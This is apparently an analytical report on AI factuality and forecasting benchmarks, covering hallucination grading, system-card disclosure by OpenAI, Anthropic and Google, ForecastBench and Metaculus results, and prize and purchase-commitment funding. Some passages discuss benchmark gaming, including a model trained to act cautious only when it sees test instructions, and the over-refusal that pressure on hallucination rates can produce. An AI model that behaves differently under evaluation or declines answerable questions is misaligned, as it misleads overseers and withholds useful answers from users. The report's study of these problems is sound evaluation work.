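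The grading instructions also affect how models express doubt. In one example, a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it does not know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the grader must record an abstention. The model gets no credit for narrowing the answer to two names, which a user might have found helpful, and it would have faced no penalty if both names had been wrong. A test that also asked for a probability could reward useful hints and penalise bad ones.

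Graders need replacing too, and a new one can change scores even if the models stay the same. When Artificial Analysis switched to a newer grader in August 2026, most models' scores on its main index changed by less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.7 points. That index averages many tests, so the effect on a single test may have been larger. Running both graders on a sample of old answers, and having people check the disagreements, would show how much of a later improvement came from the switch.

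## Getting developers to report factuality at release and compete on it

A factuality test can influence developers only if its results reach the people who choose between models. The best time to reach them is when a model is released, because journalists and buyers are comparing it with its rivals and the developer is publishing a system card. Outsiders can press the developer to include factuality results in that card. They can also test the model themselves and publish the score, so that buyers have one even if the developer doesn't report it.

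### What developers report

OpenAI has promoted its progress on hallucination for several model generations. Its *GPT-5 System Card* lists reducing hallucinations among the model's significant advances. In May 2026, the company announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts than GPT-5.3 Instant, according to AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026). That figure came from internal tests and is hard to interpret without the starting rate. It could mean a fall from 40 false claims per 100 answers to 19, or from 4 to 1.9.

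The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card contains a single test. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details and had the new model reply. It then counted how many replies contained any error and how many repeated the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both counts, especially at the settings where the models reason least. OpenAI gave the results only in a chart and did not state whether the models could search the web. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October card for two other models, again lists only this kind of test.

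Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun a test built on private conversations, so OpenAI has to describe the test well enough for readers to judge it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026) that the card provides "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

The choice of conversations may also favor the newer model. Suppose two models each make an error in 10% of conversations, but on different subjects. If a tester runs both on 100 conversations in which the older model went wrong, the older model will repeat many of its mistakes, while the newer one will go wrong in only about 10. The newer model will look far better even though the two are equally reliable. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for a set of adversarial prompts elsewhere in the card, saying that older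 models do worse partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them. For hallucinations, it warns only that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The test also misses any error that users did not notice.

Another test in the same card is closer to what a user needs to know. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a web search, disabled the search tool and checked whether they disclosed this in their final answers. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as Astra. The card reports this test under alignment, though, so a reader who looks only at the hallucination section would miss it.

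Anthropic tends to report more. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the company's September 2026 card, puts its length at over 200 pages, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, complains that OpenAI's cards leave out many things that Anthropic's include. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes three of the tests in Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview:

- ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%.
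- Questions built on a false premise. The model rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test had become harder since earlier cards, so these scores are not comparable with older ones.
- MASK, the test of lying under pressure. Outside organizations designed it, so Anthropic did not choose the questions.

The first result is useful because it separates wrong answers from "I don't know" responses. Readers can work out that the model answered at most about a third of the questions correctly, and decide whether it was too cautious.

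### Google's missing figure

In May 2026, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash its default model and announced a large expansion of AI search. Creative Collaboration's *Google won't say how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates* (2026) pointed out that the model's system card did not mention hallucinations or sycophancy, and that Google had not mentioned hallucinations in its two-hour keynote. Also covering the criticism, Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* contrasted these omissions with the safety figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, and noted that Google builds Gemini into Search, Gmail and Android.

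The omission is odd because Google has several factuality tests of its own, including the FACTS suite. It could have run any of them on the model and put the result in the card.

Google published its model card for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, along with a much longer safety document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report is organized around severe risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has more than ten pages on harmful manipulation, which bears on whether people can reason for themselves. But testing whether a model could manipulate people doesn't measure how often its ordinary answers are false.

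By then an outside evaluator had already published a figure. On September 30, the day Google announced Argon, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the model had a hallucination rate of 15%, the lowest of any leading model. Only selected users had access to Argon at the time, so same-day testing depends on developers granting early access. Google had drawn criticism for publishing no figure in May, but four months later it had one good enough to advertise, which shows that the absence of a figure from a system card is a poor guide to a model's quality.

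### How scores have changed

The table below uses results from AA-Omniscience, the test of recall that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Most come from Artificial Analysis, and The Decoder reported the net scores for the first two models. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two in the row. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly, which is about 69% of the questions it did not get right. Because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.

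| Model | Test version and date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1, November 2025 | about 36% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1, November 2025 | about 54% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, April 2026 | 57% | about 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1, April 2026 | 55% | about 49% | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1, September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1, September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 42 |
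| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1, autumn 2026 | – | 4% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1, autumn 2026 | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |

Argon appears twice because its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% when the test changed version. The new questions alone do not obviously explain the drop, since Artificial Analysis describes scores on the two versions as mostly aligned, with net scores falling by 2 points on average. The model may also have changed, since Google opened it to everyone on October 13, between the two measurements. The comparable rates for Google's large models are therefore 88%, 49% and 15%, leaving out the 4% because that improvement may be partly due to the new test version.

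The fall from 88% to 49% is the clearest sign in the table of a developer changing how its model handles uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost the same share of questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro, so greater knowledge explains little of the drop. The newer model gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of about 41, mainly because it gave more "I don't know" responses.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, down from about 37 for GPT-5.5. If Astra had guessed as readily as GPT-5.5 on the questions it could not answer, it would have given about 32, so roughly 5 points of the drop came from knowing more and 13 from guessing less.

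Anthropic's hallucination rate, by contrast, has risen. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude models had the three lowest rates, led by Claude 4.5 Haiku at 28%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current version, but it usually guesses when it lacks the answer. It still gives fewer false answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did, about 22 per 100 questions compared with about 31, because it can answer more of the questions correctly. A campaign aimed only at the hallucination rate would rate Fable 5.1 as worse than 4.1 Opus.

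Different companies have had the lowest hallucination rate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed xAI's Grok 4.20 as the lowest, and Argon is now the lowest. Competition could produce this pattern, but so could several companies changing their training for unrelated reasons, since one of them has to rank first.

### Whether the market rewards caution

Argon and Astra had almost equal net scores in September 2026. Out of 100 questions, Argon gave about 50 right answers and 7 or 8 wrong ones, while Astra gave 63 right answers and about 19 wrong ones. Astra would score higher on accuracy alone, but with the 3-point penalty per wrong answer that goes with a 75% confidence threshold, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6.

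A buyer who looks only at a headline ranking will see little of this. Under the current weights in Artificial Analysis's main index, Argon would gain 1.8 points on Astra for its lower hallucination rate and lose 1.3 for its lower accuracy, leaving it half a point ahead on these two measures. That is small, but it could still matter to a developer, since only one point separated the top two models when the current index launched in October.

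Developers give factuality mixed attention when they launch models. OpenAI featured it prominently in May for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The section headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, cover professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but not accuracy. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Google's model as one for coding, office work and cyber defense, even though Artificial Analysis credited the model's rise in the rankings partly to fewer hallucinations. These few launches suggest that companies think accuracy helps sell a consumer chatbot, but expect buyers of their most powerful models to care more about how much work a model can do.

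Tests of professional work could change that. Artificial Analysis runs a set of 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, and gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A developer that wants to sell to law firms can't offset these hallucinations in its score by completing more of the work.

### Whether publishing scores caused the improvement

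Google's case is the most promising. The test launched in November 2025 and drew attention to Gemini 3 Pro's high hallucination rate. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* then reported that Flash had a rate of 91% and would bluff rather than admit ignorance. In February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which guessed far less. This improvement followed the test and the bad coverage, and it was in the behavior that had drawn criticism.

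Google may have started earlier, because three months is a short time in which to notice a problem, change the training and release a model. There is also no good comparison group, because Artificial Analysis tested all the large developers at once. In the launch results, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's. That is at least as embarrassing as Google's figures, yet GPT-5.5 was still at about 86% the following April. If publicity prompted Google to act, it did not affect OpenAI nearly as quickly.

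I therefore grade the test's effect on hallucination rates as not shown. The improvement is well measured, and I would grade the link as documented if Google said it had trained Gemini to do better on this test.

OpenAI's later improvement is even harder to credit to the test. The company was already promoting GPT-5, one of the models in the test's first results, as hallucinating less, and its researchers had argued that ordinary accuracy scores encourage models to guess. Either could explain why Astra guesses less.

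The May 2026 criticism of Google was about disclosure, so its success should be measured differently. The critics wanted Google to include a hallucination figure in its system cards, and only publishing one there would count as a response. Argon's low hallucination rate doesn't count, especially since Google had made its largest reduction before the criticism appeared.

### How developers can look better than they are

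The simplest way for a developer to make its model look better is to choose what it is compared with. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that audits claims about AI, examined the table in Google's October launch post for Argon. Argon came first outright in 13 of 19 rows, but in ten rows Google had produced Argon's score itself. The site could check one headline claim against an outside ranking, the Vals Index. The claim held by 1.9 points, but the closest rival was a model Google had left off its chart, so readers who saw only the chart would have thought the lead was safer than it was.

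A developer can also rerun a test under different conditions and publish the best result, which is called benchmaxxing. Some experts raised this possibility with Fortune after OpenAI revised several of Astra's scores upward around its launch. Revisions can also be honest corrections. On September 22, OpenAI changed Astra's results on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. Outsiders can rerun HealthBench to check the new figures, but they can't rerun the hallucination test in the same card.

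Pressure for a low hallucination rate can produce a model that refuses too much. Per 100 questions, Argon gave 5 fewer correct answers than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also about 14 fewer wrong ones. If the two models have roughly the same knowledge, Argon declined about 19 questions that the older model would have answered, and would have got about a quarter of them right. Declining was better for users who want an answer only if it is at least 50% likely to be right, but not for every user. Caution can also affect the tone of a model's replies. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports marked improvement in hallucination and sycophancy, except for "wet blanket" responses.

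Tuning to a test is harder for outsiders to detect. Because the instructions in AA-Omniscience favor admitting ignorance, a developer could train a model to be cautious when it sees such instructions and leave it just as overconfident in ordinary conversation. Private questions would not reveal this, because the model would respond to the instructions rather than remember the answers. A tester could catch it by removing the instructions or by asking similar questions in the middle of an ordinary chat.

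Private questions help against memorized answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them more weight in September to prevent gaming, and 60% of its main index now rests on private questions or answers. According to Pearl (2026) in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had entered the index in fourth place the week before the new version came out. It lost that position in the new version, and its distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12. This could mean that Moonshot had tuned its model to the older public tests, but the new index also added scientific work, on which Kimi is much weaker than the leaders. When a model's rank changes after the test changes, that is a reason to look at the individual results, but it is not enough to accuse the developer of cheating.

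### What to ask for

A buyer, journalist or regulator who wants a useful factuality disclosure should ask the developer for:

- results on at least one test that outsiders designed and can run, with its version, the date, the instructions and the reasoning setting;
- the number of correct, wrong, partly correct and declined answers;
- the number of questions and how the developer chose them, including whether they came from older models' mistakes;
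- results with and without web search, and with the search tool broken;
- a second run in which the model must give its best guess, which shows how many correct answers its caution withholds;
- scores for the previous model and the strongest rivals under the same conditions;
- a dated record of every later correction, with the old figures still visible.

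## Running forecasting benchmarks that AI developers enter

In a forecasting benchmark, models estimate the probability of future events and are scored once the outcomes are clear. Developers cannot train a model on the answers, as they can with a factuality test, because the answers do not exist yet. A model also needs more than recall to score well, because it has to find evidence, weigh it and judge how sure to be.

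### Why the questions must still be open

A quicker method is backtesting, in which a tester asks about events that happened after the model's training data end. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is risky. Estimates of where the training data end may be wrong, and fine-tuning can add newer facts. A model with a search tool can also find a page written after the event.

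Metaculus (2026), which runs an online forecasting platform, reviewed claims that AI had matched superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. It distrusted these claims because they relied on backtests, which use questions whose outcomes are already known. The backtest it considered most careful put a system called AIA Forecaster very slightly ahead of superforecasters. But the system's makers acknowledged that 1.65% of search results leaked later information, which could matter with so small a lead. Their live test covered only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices instead of superforecasters.

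Open questions rule out this kind of leak, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that testing a model on them can take months, and by the end the developer may have replaced the model. Open questions also don't stop a model from copying other people's forecasts.

### Working out a Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score. If f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the score for one question is

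(f − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an event that happens, 30% to one that doesn't, and 60% to another that doesn't. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average about 0.16. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

If the true chance of an event is p, the score that a forecaster should expect is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

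The term (f − p)² is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. For an event with a 70% chance, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and answering 90% gives a worse 0.25. A developer therefore gains nothing by making its model sound more confident than it should be.

The term p(1 − p) measures uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. It varies by question, from 0.25 for a coin toss to almost zero for a near-certainty, so raw Brier scores are a poor way to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

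### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute releases a new set of 500 ForecastBench questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the two types, which count equally towards the overall score:

- Dataset questions come from templates filled in with public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than its average over the previous year.
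- Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

Karger and colleagues give developers 24 hours to answer, partly to make it impractical for people to fill in the forecasts by hand.

The institute adjusts each score for the question's difficulty. For market questions, it takes the market price on the day forecasts were due and subtracts that price's squared error from the forecaster's squared error. If the market gave 90% to an event that did not happen, its error was 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% has an error of 0.64 and an adjusted score of −0.17, which is better than the market's. For dataset questions, which have no market price, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. If forecasters who do well elsewhere all do badly on a question, the model treats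 that question as hard.

A new entry joins the main ranking after 50 days, because the institute found that it needs about that long to estimate performance reliably. A preliminary ranking, which covers only dataset questions, usually appears after about ten days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that this preliminary ranking can mislead, since four Google DeepMind models were ahead of superforecasters on it in March 2026 but only one still was in April.

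### From a clear human lead to parity

The institute collected its superforecasters' predictions in July 2024. In the original paper, the superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001), and leading models did only about as well as the median member of the public.

By October 2025, the best model had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute then invited outside teams to enter systems that could use any tools the teams liked. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, put the remaining gap at 0.017, with entries from Elon Musk's xAI and the forecasting company Cassi AI tied for second place.

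The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* followed on July 16, 2026. It tested whether each leading entry was as accurate as superforecasters and reported p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, but this does not show that they are equally accurate. On market questions alone, Cassi was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters.

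The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post.

### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, which grew out of a tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with machines. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the July result compares improving machines with people who forecast once, two years earlier. Those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research suggests that superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions are unlike those decision-makers ask. One of the market questions was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

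The Forecasting Research Institute concedes part of this, saying that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time because the newest models and the superforecasters haven't forecast any of the same questions. People may also have improved. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

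I think the objection succeeds against the claim that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. It is much weaker against the narrower finding that the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters did under ForecastBench's 2024 conditions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides newer evidence of human skill, reporting a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races. But it included no AI system, and the races were not independent tests. Superforecasters were more confident than the market in several Democrats who won, so a single correct judgment about the national mood could explain much of their lead.

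### Do the entrants add anything to the market price?

ForecastBench's market questions include a recent market price, so a model can do well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Cassi's January entry compared its forecast with the market price and re-evaluated the forecast if the two differed greatly, which improved its score by nearly 0.01.

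*The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, tested 527 entries against the market. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, two entries, Cassi's (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' (p = 0.017), did significantly better.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the point of comparison, but less convincing for Cassi, which had drawn attention by ranking first on largely the same questions.

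The test was also harder than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus describes the market price as the one entrants were given, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084. Only entrants with search tools could have looked it up. About a quarter of entries on the published leaderboard beat the score that copying the older price would have earned, although Dominus did not test how many did so by luck.

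The figures below are for market questions in August 2026. They use the Brier Index, a scale ForecastBench adopted in March, on which a perfect score is 100.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the question | 70.9 |
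| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

A developer could therefore gain almost 20 points over the runs without a price just by copying the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, also found that general models added little to the price, and that superforecasters added far more. These results don't contradict the parity finding, because the superforecasters saw the price too. One of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

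Dominus also found that the index drifts. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the pool of questions used to set the scale had become harder. A regulator tracking a developer over time should use the adjusted Brier score instead, which stayed at −0.0173 for the superforecasters.

### Metaculus's tournaments

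Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having professional forecasters compete each season. It began in 2024 with four quarterly tournaments worth $30,000 each. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the current program, which offers $175,000 a year. Most of that goes to three $50,000 tournaments, and the rest goes to MiniBench, a $1,000 contest that runs every two weeks.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how 173 automated forecasters, or bots, answered up to 297 scored questions in spring 2026, including numeric and multiple-choice ones. The bots had 90 minutes for each question. Ten professional human forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could read one another's forecasts and comments, which Metaculus hid from the bots. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into a team, choosing them by their results on questions the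 Pros had not answered so that lucky answers would not bias the comparison.

For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bot team's score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pros' probability)

If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 75%, the bots score about −22. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for Pros |
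|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest difference, so the Pros' tiny lead could easily be luck. Human Pros still took the top four individual places, down from the top nine in spring.

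These results support the July finding well because they come from different questions and from current human forecasters who could discuss their work. They also fit results from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the Cup's top ten places in August.

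### Added tools and base models

Metaculus also enters dozens of its own bots, which use the same short instructions with different models. One of them won the tournament in early 2025, but the best placed 18th in spring 2026. This suggests that the search methods and other tools entrants build around a model have become more important.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of tools, though, because entrants could switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Metaculus's best bot used GPT-5.1, but nine of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered its survey used GPT-5.4.

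A comparison from fall 2025 is more useful because it held the model constant. Top bots built on GPT-5 beat Metaculus's plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good tools improve scores as much as around nine months of model progress, with a range of roughly 6 to 12 months.

### Whether developers compete

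Forecasting benchmarks clearly give specialist firms a reason to improve. Cassi, Preseen, Mantic and Lightning Rod all enter these contests, and a good result helps them sell forecasts. Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* (2026), for example, cites ForecastBench's standings to promote the company. Between January and July, Cassi refined how its system gathers and organizes information. These firms also have other reasons to improve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market.

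Among the large laboratories, xAI and Google DeepMind have submitted entries to ForecastBench. xAI's first entry simply averaged eight forecasts from a preview of Grok 4.20 with its standard search and coding tools. This shows that xAI was interested in the result, but not that it trained the model differently to get it. OpenAI and Anthropic models also appear in the rankings, but their developers did not necessarily enter them, because ForecastBench and Metaculus run many models themselves. Metaculus (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as donors of free model use for tournament entrants, which makes entry cheaper for others without committing the donors to compete.

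There is much less evidence that AI developers use forecasting scores to sell new models. Neither OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra nor Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon made forecasting a main selling point, though a score may appear in a longer table of results. It is also unclear whether Anthropic and xAI use forecasting scores this way, since their support for forecasting contests is only weak evidence of how they advertise their models.

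Evidence shows that developers build and submit entries in response to the benchmarks, but not that the benchmarks affect how general models are trained. General models were already getting better at forecasting before ForecastBench accepted outside entries, and general progress in reasoning could explain that. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

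A funder who wants to influence the large laboratories should test each general model at release, with the same instructions and tools, and publish the result quickly. A prize for the best system mostly rewards whoever builds the tools around the model. Seven of the ten best bot makers in Metaculus's spring tournament were hobbyists, and $50,000 in prize money is unlikely to change a large laboratory's plans.

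### Choices for an organizer

Choosing relevant questions is the first priority, because developers who compete will improve at whatever the benchmark measures. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so there is little left to find out. An organizer could ask ministries, hospitals or businesses for questions that bear on decisions they have to make. Many would be conditional, such as how a new policy would affect crime. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, so parity on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones.

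Fresh human baselines are expensive, and a small one gives little evidence of whether people or AIs forecast better. In spring 2026, the Pros led by 1.25 points on Metaculus's 99 shared questions, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Reducing the margin to the size of the lead would take roughly 830 questions, or more than eight seasons at the same rate. It may be better to combine several seasons than to announce a winner after each one. Both benchmarks rank the AI's own forecasts, which cannot show whether its users end up with better judgment. To test that, an organizer could add a group of people who forecast with the AI's help.

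A developer that enters many systems can benefit from luck. If a company submits 20 equally good systems and each has an independent 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than the market, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The real figure would be lower, because entries that answer the same questions are not fully independent, but extra entries would still improve the developer's odds. An organizer can require each developer to name one main entry in advance, or let developers enter several systems in a qualifying round and then test the best one on new questions, much as Metaculus does when it chooses its bot team.

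Copying market prices is hard to ban, since a model with a search tool can look them up. Dominus suggests having the leaderboard show the score a forecaster would get by repeating the given price, which takes almost no work. New questions that have no market are a stronger safeguard, especially if they close quickly. Checking the market is sensible when a user wants the best available estimate, so an organizer could keep some market questions and report those scores separately. The score on questions without a market better predicts how well a model will do on most of what people ask it.

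## Choosing between grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments

A funder can support tools that help people reason through grants, prizes or advance purchase commitments, which differ mainly in who loses money when the work fails. A grant pays a team to try. Prize money has brought hobbyists and small firms into forecasting tournaments. An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it to a set standard.

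| Instrument | Who pays for failure | What the funder must settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | The team, the plan and the budget |
| Prize | Every entrant who does not win | The goal, the deadline and the judge |
| Advance commitment | The developer, who may also lose money if few people want the finished product | The standard, price, volume, length of contract and judge |

A grant-maker has to know who is likely to do good work. Someone offering a prize doesn't need to know this, but has to know what a good result looks like. Someone making an advance purchase commitment also needs a fair idea of what the product is worth and how many people will use it.

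### How large a prize has to be

A team has a financial reason to enter a contest if

p × V ≥ C

where p is its chance of winning, V is the prize and C is what it would spend. A team that would spend $3 million for a 40% chance of winning needs a prize of at least $7.5 million. If three such teams share that 40% chance equally, each has a chance of about 13.3% and needs $22.5 million.

In the three-team case, the funder offers three times as much for the same 40% chance of a result. Extra teams are worth paying for only if they make success more likely. Suppose instead that each team has its own independent 40% chance of reaching the goal, and that the winner is picked at random if more than one succeeds. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Each team then has about a 26% chance of winning, and a prize of about $11.5 million is enough.

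On average the funder would pay out 78% of that prize, or $9 million, the same as three grants of $3 million would cost. The advantage of the prize is that the funder pays nothing if all three teams fail.

Real teams usually need more than the break-even amount, because they have to raise the $3 million first and will probably not get it back. But some will accept less if entering brings them customers, publicity or a published paper, and small prizes depend heavily on these side benefits. If they are worth $2 million to the lone team, the prize has to cover only the remaining $1 million of expected cost, so $2.5 million is enough.

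### When quality is hard to define

Forecasting accuracy has an agreed measure, the Brier score. There is no equivalent for a tool meant to help a minister weigh an argument, and a contract that ties payment to the wrong measure can make the tool worse. A company that earns a fee for each claim it checks will prefer easy claims. If its fee depends on user satisfaction, it has a reason to tell users they were right.

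Grants fit best at this early stage, when nobody can yet write a good test. The funder can judge a plan, look at early versions and let the team change direction. Part of the grant can pay for developing the test.

A prize can still work if experts can recognize a good result. ARC Prize (2025), a contest for AI systems that solve unfamiliar puzzles, pays for papers as well as scores. Its top paper award that year was $50,000, twice the award for the highest score. The winning paper described a tiny network that solved only about 8% of the harder puzzles. A contest judged by score alone would have paid little or nothing for it, yet the team with the highest score, 24%, had built part of its system from the same kind of network.

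Expert judging has drawbacks too. Every entry has to be assessed, and the contest received 90 papers in 2025 and 708 in 2026. The contest's rules also leave awards to the organizers' discretion. That let them add five runners-up in 2025 when the papers were unusually good, but a team about to spend $3 million would want an enforceable promise of payment.

An advance purchase commitment suits a later stage, when a product almost exists and testers can measure its quality, but its likely users have little money or little reason to buy it.

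### The vaccine model

The best-tested advance commitment paid for pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. Rich countries already had the vaccine, but manufacturers had little reason to build factories to supply poor countries, whose governments could pay only a few dollars a dose. Five governments and the Gates Foundation therefore pledged $1.5 billion, and the scheme began operating in 2009.

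A vaccine had to meet a published standard, including which strains it covered. The manufacturer agreed to supply it for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors added $3.50 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. Each company's share of the $1.5 billion equaled the share it promised to supply of a target of 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million a year, or 15% of the target, could earn $225 million in top-ups, enough for about 64 million of the 300 million doses it would supply over the decade.

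The top-up helped repay the cost of new factories, and the price cap stopped companies from charging more once countries depended on the vaccine. Companies still carried some risk because countries had to ask for the doses.

GSK and Pfizer began supplying vaccine under the scheme within about a year, and the Serum Institute of India added a cheaper one a decade later. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But GSK and Pfizer had almost finished developing their products when the donors made the commitment, so the scheme is much better evidence that a commitment can expand supply than that it can lead to an invention.

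### A commitment for forecasting or fact-checking

A commitment for AI forecasting could copy this structure. The figures here are only illustrative:

- Standard: public agencies write 1,000 new questions that have no market price. The tool's average Brier score must be at least as good as that of a panel of superforecasters who answer them at the same time.
- Price: an agency pays $20 for each forecast, and the funder adds $180.
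- Volume: the funder tops up the first 50,000 forecasts, at a total cost of $9 million. The supplier must go on selling at $20 for two more years.
- Judge: an independent group selects the questions, settles disputed outcomes and retests the tool every six months.

Paying $20 per forecast gives the agency a reason not to order forecasts it will never use. If that payment also covers the cost of producing each forecast, the $9 million in top-ups repays the supplier's development costs. A company that would spend $3 million for a 40% chance of meeting the standard can expect $3.6 million in top-ups on average if it has no rival, so it should enter. If it expects to split the top-ups evenly with a competitor that is certain to qualify, it can expect only $1.8 million and should stay out.

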